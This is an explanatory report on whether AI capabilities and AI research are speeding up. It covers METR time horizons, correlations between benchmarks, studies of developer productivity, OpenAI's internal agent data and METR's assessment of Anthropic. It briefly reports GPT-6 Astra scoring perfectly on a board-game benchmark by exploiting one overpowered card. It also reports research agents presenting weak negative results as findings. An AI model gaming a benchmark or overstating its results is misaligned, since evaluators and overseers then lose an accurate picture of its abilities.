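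METR has since looked at more than a single number. In a July 2026 survey in its *Notes*, Tom Cunningham reviews ways to compare agents when their performance changes with the amount spent.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, covers only public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which fits a steady trend better than a sharp upward bend, although a slight bend would be hard to tell from an exponential.

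Models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that a program cannot easily grade, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

These results support the view that recent gains are concentrated in checkable tasks, but they cannot show how fast judgment is improving, because a task that every model fails cannot reveal gradual progress.

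## Whether scores on different tests rise together

METR's time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, and the capability indices lean toward programming and mathematics. A speedup on these measures is evidence of a general speedup only if AI's other abilities improve along with its programming and mathematics. Researchers usually start by checking whether models that do well on one test also do well on others.

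### Correlations and common factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if there is no such link, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. The table shows the scores of six invented models on three tests.

| Model | Year | Coding | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
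| B | 1 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| D | 2 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| E | 3 | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| F | 3 | 65 | 75 | 75 |

The correlation is 0.88 between coding and mathematics, 0.93 between coding and reading, and 0.89 between mathematics and reading.

Researchers use factor analysis, or the related method of principal component analysis, to replace many scores per model with a few numbers. Principal component analysis puts all the tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If there are k tests and every pair has about the same correlation r, this first component accounts for the following share of the variation:

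share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Here k is 3 and r is about 0.90, so the share is 93 percent. One number per model reproduces nearly the whole table, but this doesn't establish that the number measures general ability.

But the average score on every test is 30 in year 1, 50 in year 2 and 70 in year 3. Subtracting those averages leaves this:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
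| A | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| B | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| C | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| D | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| E | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| F | −5 | +5 | +5 |

All three correlations are now exactly zero, and the first component's share falls to 33 percent, the lowest possible with three tests. The strong common factor came entirely from later models scoring higher on all three tests.

### What studies of real models found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation. Part of the difference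 arises because the models took longer tests, which reduces the effect of chance on scores, but the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor general intelligence.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) used scores on seven standard benchmarks to predict how models would do on other tasks. Three components accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in those scores. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family of models, the component scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

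In the data behind the ECI, the first component accounts for about half the variation, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It probably reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, so a speedup at Anthropic may not be a speedup in everything.

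Larger and newer datasets also contain a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) could find only 23 percent of the possible scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In the parts of the data with no missing scores, two factors accounted for over 90 percent of the variation.

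The number of factors depends on the choice of tests and models. *ADELE technical blog* gives this as the reason that an earlier study found three factors and Ilić found one. The number also depends on the statistical model. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. When Kearns assumed that scores rise in a straight line with ability, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. With an S-shaped curve, like the one the ECI uses, the same scores produced three sizable factors, which accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent.

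### Newer, bigger and trained for everything

To remove the effect of release date, researchers fit a line that predicts each test score from the date, subtract the predicted score from the actual one, and repeat the analysis on the differences. The same method works for model size or training compute. Krakauer (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026) and Zhu (*One Capability or Many?*, 2026) removed the effect of date, while Kearns used an S-shaped curve to remove the effect of model size.

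| Study | Models | Tests | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Removing the date eliminated the common factor in the invented table, but most of it remains in the real data. So neither date nor size alone explains why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

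The correlation that remains after removing the release date need not reflect a single ability, however. Companies often release a large model and a smaller, cheaper one at about the same time, and the large one is usually better at everything. Zhu's data also count the same model separately at different reasoning settings, and models tend to do worse on all tests when they reason less. Zhu notes that later models contain real improvements, so if general ability has grown steadily, removing the date also removes that growth.

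Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar correlations between test scores. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies train for all of them at once. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component weak evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat stronger evidence.

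The distinction affects how easily better AI models could speed up AI research. In the deep world, a model that gets better at programming should also get better at choosing experiments. But companies in the contingent world would have to train that judgment separately, and AI research could stall if it needed a skill they didn't know how to train.

Krakauer argues that the common factor is already weakening as models specialize. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group has only four models, far too few to establish a decline. Saturation could also lower the percentage, because small random differences decide the ranking when every model scores near the top of a test.

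### Rising together at different speeds

Researchers can learn little about acceleration from even a very high correlation. Suppose that successive models score 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 on one test and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on another. The pace of progress doubled on the first test and stayed the same on the second, yet the correlation is 0.98. To find out whether a speedup is general, researchers have to fit a trend to each test and compare the trends, as Epoch AI did when it found that progress on WeirdML V2 had continued at a steady pace.

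METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were therefore typical of this group.

Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, attributes 75 percent of the failures it examined to them. But models were also far behind on WebArena, which lets them read the underlying structure of a page.

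Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR used a different method for Tesla's system and found that its horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year. That means it grew about 1.5-fold a year, compared with eightfold for a horizon that doubles every four months. METR found no meaningful horizon for questions about videos, because longer videos were hardly any harder for the models.

These horizons are out of date, as the best software horizon has since risen to roughly 17 hours. METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison is good evidence that fast growth in 2025 was not limited to METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about abilities in general. Many of the human times were estimates, and benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR also notes that the benchmarks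 barely cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Testing models on something unusual that companies have not trained for could distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Epoch AI's EBR-bench is close to such a test. A model repeatedly plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game, and takes notes between attempts. There are 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Most of the model's playthroughs are practice, and only the last few count.

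By July 2026, gains on broad benchmarks had not given the best AI models the ability to learn one board game from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that they barely improved, even over 30 playthroughs, and stayed far below an expert who had reached 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher. The models also tried few strategies, and a guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

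Within months, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which summarizes that researcher's reports. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip much of the game's strategy. The best human player had used it too.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by December 4 the best models averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the top player. The human scores come from 13 people who played under similar conditions that summer. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice, and other leading models gained two or three.

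This result fits the deep world better than the July result did, because an ability that had lagged caught up without any known effort to train for this game. But companies may have trained models on other games or on taking notes, and outsiders don't know whether they did. Models have also improved quickly at the computer card game *Slay the Spire*. A program can keep score in both games, so the gains are compatible with the view that AI is speeding up mainly on checkable tasks.

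### When one score predicts another

Scores on narrow tests predict scores on a new test well when the new test resembles old ones and the new model resembles earlier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five benchmarks predict a model's other public scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In a stricter check, they predicted the scores of 27 models using five known scores for each model and only data from before its release. The median error was 4.8 points. Half the errors were larger than that, so the method is better at roughly estimating a model's scores than at detecting a small change in the pace of progress.

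Scores on similar tests rise together only somewhat more closely than scores on different types of tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, but warns that comparing models from widely separated dates raises such figures. Zhu found that four tests meant to represent paid work did not form a separate factor. But several factors predicted scores on those tests slightly better than one general factor did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best.

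A test can stop predicting general capability when companies train for it. Suppose that in the past, each 10-point gain on a puzzle test came with a 2-point gain on an index of general capability. If a company then trains a model on similar puzzles and its score rises 40 points, the old relationship predicts an 8-point gain in general capability that may not exist. If every company trains for the same set of tests, scores on those tests will keep rising together, so the correlation between them can stay high even when the prediction is wrong.

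GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely across tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Familiarity with the older flaws could explain the gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder.

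A model can also rank differently on different broad indices. Astra took the lead on the ECI, but on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis it only tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 points. The blogger Willison quotes the company as placing Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A forecaster would judge Astra's progress differently depending on which index they used.

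Test scores also fail to predict abilities that no test covers. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that factor analysis can detect an ability only if some test measures it and the models differ enough on it. For example, adding more mathematics tests cannot show whether models can manage a team.

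## Whether benchmark gains appear in real work

A benchmark can exaggerate how useful AI is and still measure the pace of progress correctly. Suppose AI agents always did half as well at work as on tests. If their test scores doubled, their performance at work would double too. The benchmark trend is misleading only if that ratio changes over time. Most studies of real work compare the two at one moment, and the few that track them over time cover less than two years.

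### Code changes that pass automated tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI model edits a project's code, and a program runs tests to check whether the edit fixed the problem. The maintainers who run such projects are harder to satisfy than the tests, because they also have to read and extend the code later. METR (March 2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

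After allowing for inconsistent reviewing, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. METR had also submitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. It therefore treated 68 percent as a full score, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

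Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR also expects better instructions would remove many of the faults. The study is strong evidence that a benchmark score of 60 percent doesn't mean a model does 60 percent of the work, but it doesn't show a limit on what the models can do.

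METR's study provides much weaker evidence about pace. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could have been growing or shrinking. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later scores on this benchmark are hard to interpret because, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns, it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions may have been in the models' training data.

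### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers thought it was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified without help, so a model could score respectably on a benchmark without speeding up real work.

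METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

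Both later intervals include zero. Bowley objects to posts that presented the 18 percent as a proven productivity gain, because METR itself called the new data unreliable.

The design had stopped working because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't help with the others. AI then cuts the total by 15 percent, from 20 hours to 17. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial would measure no saving.

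Agents that work in parallel cause a different problem. A developer who runs three agents for two hours may finish three tasks in that time, but could record two hours for each on the timesheet.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6 percent across all tasks and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were most likely to hold back tasks of the second kind, so the higher estimate gives some idea of the benefit the trial missed. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the effect material. Developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup in about a year, but the trial cannot show how large the change was.

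### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have better data on the work that matters most for a feedback loop, since their own researchers use agents every day. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organization used 3.1 agent workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its humans worked. In a November update, OpenAI reported that by October each researcher was using 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Because the August figure is per human workday and the October figure is per calendar day, the ratio of the two doesn't measure the growth between those months.

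Running time measures effort rather than results, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem.

Success rates are closer to results. OpenAI groups the tasks that researchers give to agents by how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. The September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. According to OpenAI, agents' success without human help changed as follows:

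| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks rose by a factor of 2.7 in seven months. But people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months before the September report.

Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them, and 25 percent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader groups of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Success did not simply depend on whether the work was checkable or open-ended. Tests can catch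 many faults in code, yet coding tasks are near the bottom, while communication, which is harder to grade automatically, is near the top. However, the groups may differ in difficulty, and a classifier may accept a plausible report more readily than a program that crashes.

There are some signs of a practical effect at OpenAI. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month since January 2025, although their computing power had also grown. They also posted fewer requests in one of the main technical help channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI cautions that overall research progress probably won't grow as fast as these numbers, because work that agents can't do will take up more of people's time.

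Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. It shows success by task length for a single period, so it doesn't show whether success changed over time.

### Minutes at work and hours on benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates that agents reach 80 percent success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent time horizon of about four hours in early 2026. For later models, Naam converted capability-index scores into time horizons and got roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

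If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would lag behind the benchmark by 22 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. That would delay a feedback loop but not prevent it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than it would have under METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario.

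We can check this roughly with OpenAI's published percentages. For each month, we can fit METR's S-shaped curve to the two success rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their time ranges).

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

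The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because two points can't determine the curve for tasks much shorter than two hours. The difference between the rows is more informative. Doubling every 131 days means growing about 3.1 times in seven months. On real work at OpenAI, growth was nearly that fast at 50 percent success but far slower at 80 percent. The agents learned to do many more long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, so whether the gap is widening depends on how much reliability the work requires.

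Some short tasks fail for reasons outside the agent's control, such as an impossible or unclear request or a broken tool. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this. If one request in ten cannot succeed for such reasons, an agent that completes 80 percent of the others has an overall success rate of 72 percent. On the October curve, that rate corresponds to tasks of 32 minutes instead of 16. The assumption therefore doubles the estimate, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share of such requests. Still, 32 minutes is far below nine hours, so the adjustment affects Naam's exact number much more than the conclusion that real work lags behind.

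A difference in how people time the tasks could explain much more of the gap. METR's task lengths are for skilled people who are new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, nine hours on METR's scale would be between 30 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes on OpenAI's, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to ten times and argues that the observed gaps are larger. But the 5-to-18 range and the nine hours are both imprecise, because METR's comparison used only a few of its own problems and the nine hours is a conversion from index scores.

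This explanation applies to the size of the gap but not its growth, since contractors would have been slower than staff in March too. A change in the tasks could explain the growth. Suppose that in March researchers gave agents 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones, and the agents completed 60 percent of the routine tasks and 10 percent of the hard ones. In October researchers gave them 40 routine tasks and 60 hard ones, and they completed 80 percent of the routine tasks and 30 percent of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 50 percent in both months, even though the agents improved by 20 points on each kind of task. Accounting for task length does not remove this problem, because two tasks that both take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

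The mix may also have shifted the other way if researchers learned which requests work and stopped making the others. That would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may account for some of the measured gain. If OpenAI gave each new model the same set of real tasks, the results would settle this better than either company's current chart.

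Benchmark tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges: its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and seldom penalize mistakes. These differences are good reason to expect lower success at work, so Naam's finding is probably right in direction even if the comparison exaggerates its size. Neither critique can be tested on Anthropic, where METR found the largest speedup, because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

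### Have discoveries sped up?

Counting new discoveries avoids some of these problems, because a new result is useful even if no one can say how long it should have taken. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in slope around January 2026 and finds a sharp acceleration in security, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

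The security figures count newly disclosed vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might be able to use:

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 |

AI's role in finding flaws is clearest in the two smaller projects, cURL and OpenSSL. The records link 15 of cURL's 36 flaws to AI and confirm that AI discovered 18 of OpenSSL's 39. The share marked as AI-related is 11 percent for Firefox and 1.3 percent for Microsoft, though finders do not always say how they found a flaw. A larger share of the new flaws are minor, and the number that attackers use has grown much less than the total. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 45 percent more disclosed flaws than in the previous six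 months, but 10 percent more exploited ones. This difference may narrow, because flaws can be exploited years after disclosure.

In mathematics, the number of new papers is hard to interpret. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but many of these papers may add little. Lists of open problems are a better measure, since mathematicians chose the problems before AI could solve them. Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the first eight months of 2026, mathematicians and AI models solved two more problems and half of another. AI contributed to one of the two full solutions and to the partial one.

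AI also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. The number of solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős rose too, but the dates in that record are unreliable, and METR cannot explain an earlier increase in 2024. METR thinks progress in mathematics has become somewhat faster overall, though the evidence from any one list is weak.

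The algorithm series matter more for AI research, and none of the seven had clearly changed its rate of improvement by August. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent speedup. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, improved by 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent in the four years from 2022 to 2025. An AI system set a record in one contest by cutting the time to train an image classifier by about 23 percent, but people had made larger improvements before.

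The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, is the series most like work at an AI laboratory. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR had credited AI with only five contributions, though some people may have used AI without mentioning it. In a related experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4 percent. However, the human estimate is very uncertain, and further gains may cost more because many people have already improved the code.

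Ease of checking cannot explain this pattern by itself. A computer can time an algorithm more easily than a mathematician can judge a paper, yet progress on algorithms sped up least. METR suggests that people may have spent far more money looking for security flaws, that some problems suit language models better, or that the records differ in quality. AI companies may also keep new algorithms secret, since a laboratory gains little by publishing a cheaper way to train its models. This possibility is a serious weakness in using public records to test for a feedback loop. Anthropic also limits how its public model Claude Fable 5 responds to requests for help developing leading language models, so volunteers may lack access to abilities that the company's staff use.

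### Larger results in mathematics

The evidence from mathematics became stronger soon after METR's study. In September, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. When METR compiled its records in August, only one of the seven had been solved, in work published in 2002 and 2003.

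No company could have trained its model on the answer to such a problem, so AI's gains cannot come only from familiarity with tests. But AI has solved too few of these problems to estimate a rate of progress. Mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI. Mathematicians had stated the problem precisely, everyone agreed that it was worth solving, and others can check a proof step by step. A researcher deciding which experiment should get next month's computing budget has none of these advantages.

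### Checkable and open-ended work

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation for this difference. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of whether the model succeeded. A program can supply millions of these signals for code or mathematics, but no signal for good writing or advice is as easy to produce and as reliable. If companies rely on this kind of training, abilities that a program can check should improve faster than others. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals at work often change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

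Kapoor and colleagues argue that this gap is growing and that forecasts of recursive self-improvement mostly rely on tests of checkable tasks. Their main evidence is a new kind of experiment, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. It could use the web but could not look up the findings, because they were not public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

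The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. Both papers still got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then treated the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same faults.

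Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach. But many of the faults, such as ignoring the page limit or drawing unsupported conclusions, do not depend on taste. The experiment is good evidence that in mid-2026 an agent could do the engineering for an AI research project and still fail at the research. It is weaker evidence about the end of the year, because several stronger models have come out since.

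Earlier tests showed a similar weakness, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents. Models from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts on AI research tasks with short time limits but lost when the limits were longer. In another study, reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the human projects. A test that grades only proposals can therefore overrate a model.

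The evidence supports a large gap between checkable and open-ended work, but showing that the gap is growing requires measuring each kind of work at least twice, at different times. Kapoor and colleagues had not yet repeated their experiment when they described a "growing chasm" in November, though they plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. METR's study of code maintainers tracked both kinds of grading over time, but the difference in their rates of improvement was too uncertain to show a growing gap. OpenAI's data are more encouraging for agents because success at real research tasks doubled in seven months, though many of those tasks had definite outcomes that a classifier could identify.

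METR's November tests include an early sign of progress on judgment. None of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, but METR rated those of some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar". Two coarse grades a year apart cannot show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or at a similar rate from a lower start. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

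## How much of the speedup comes from AI doing AI research

OpenAI's agents completed far more research tasks in October 2026 than in March, but OpenAI's models may not have improved any faster as a result. An AI company's progress can also speed up because it buys more chips, hires more people, finds a better training method or catches up with its rivals. To credit AI with a speedup, researchers have to rule out these other causes or estimate how much they contributed.

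Something can explain a speedup in AI progress only if its own pace has changed. If a company triples the computing power it uses for training every year, and each tripling brings about the same gain in ability, then training compute explains much of the company's progress but none of a speedup. For compute to contribute twice as much each year, the company would have to multiply it by nine instead of three.

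Each possible cause should leave its own traces:

| Cause | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Training runs grow by a larger factor each year than before |
| More staff or money | Hiring or spending on experiments speeds up, and progress follows some months later |
| A new method | Several companies speed up within months of each other, mostly on tasks that suit the method |
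| Catching up | One company gains on the field, then slows down once it leads |
| AI's own help | Progress is fastest where researchers use AI most, and speeds up again as the models get better |

The faster trend that began in 2024 fits the third row, since several companies released their first reasoning models within months of each other. The traces often overlap, because a company may catch up thanks to an AI that is good at research, or discover a new method through an experiment that AI made cheap enough to try.

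A company could separate the causes by withholding AI from half of its research teams, chosen at random, and comparing the teams' results a year later. A leading company is very unlikely to agree to this while it competes with others. METR struggled to run a much smaller version with software developers, because many refused to work without AI even on single tasks. The available evidence therefore comes from company records, interviews and rough calculations.

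### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that AI companies normally keep secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees. They also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, how much code teams produced, and records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

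METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's simpler summary, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, is that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

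The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which gave estimated multipliers from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. A multiplier of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no speedup, so the benchmark scores are less conclusive than the interval suggests.

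METR also based its overall judgment on other evidence, much of which it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Estimates of the speedup had been rising through the autumn. Zvi notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and about six weeks later METR estimated 1.9 times. After a one-time jump, the estimates would normally fall, because each later model that returned to the old pace would lower them. The newest models therefore make a lasting change more likely, although a few models with unusually high scores could also raise the estimates.

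METR's firmest conclusion about the causes is that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. This rules out the first row of the table but not the second, because researchers and the chips they use for experiments are separate inputs from training compute.

METR thinks that when the speedup began in late 2025, causes other than AI probably played a large part. By October 2026, it attributed most of the speedup, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. That number is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

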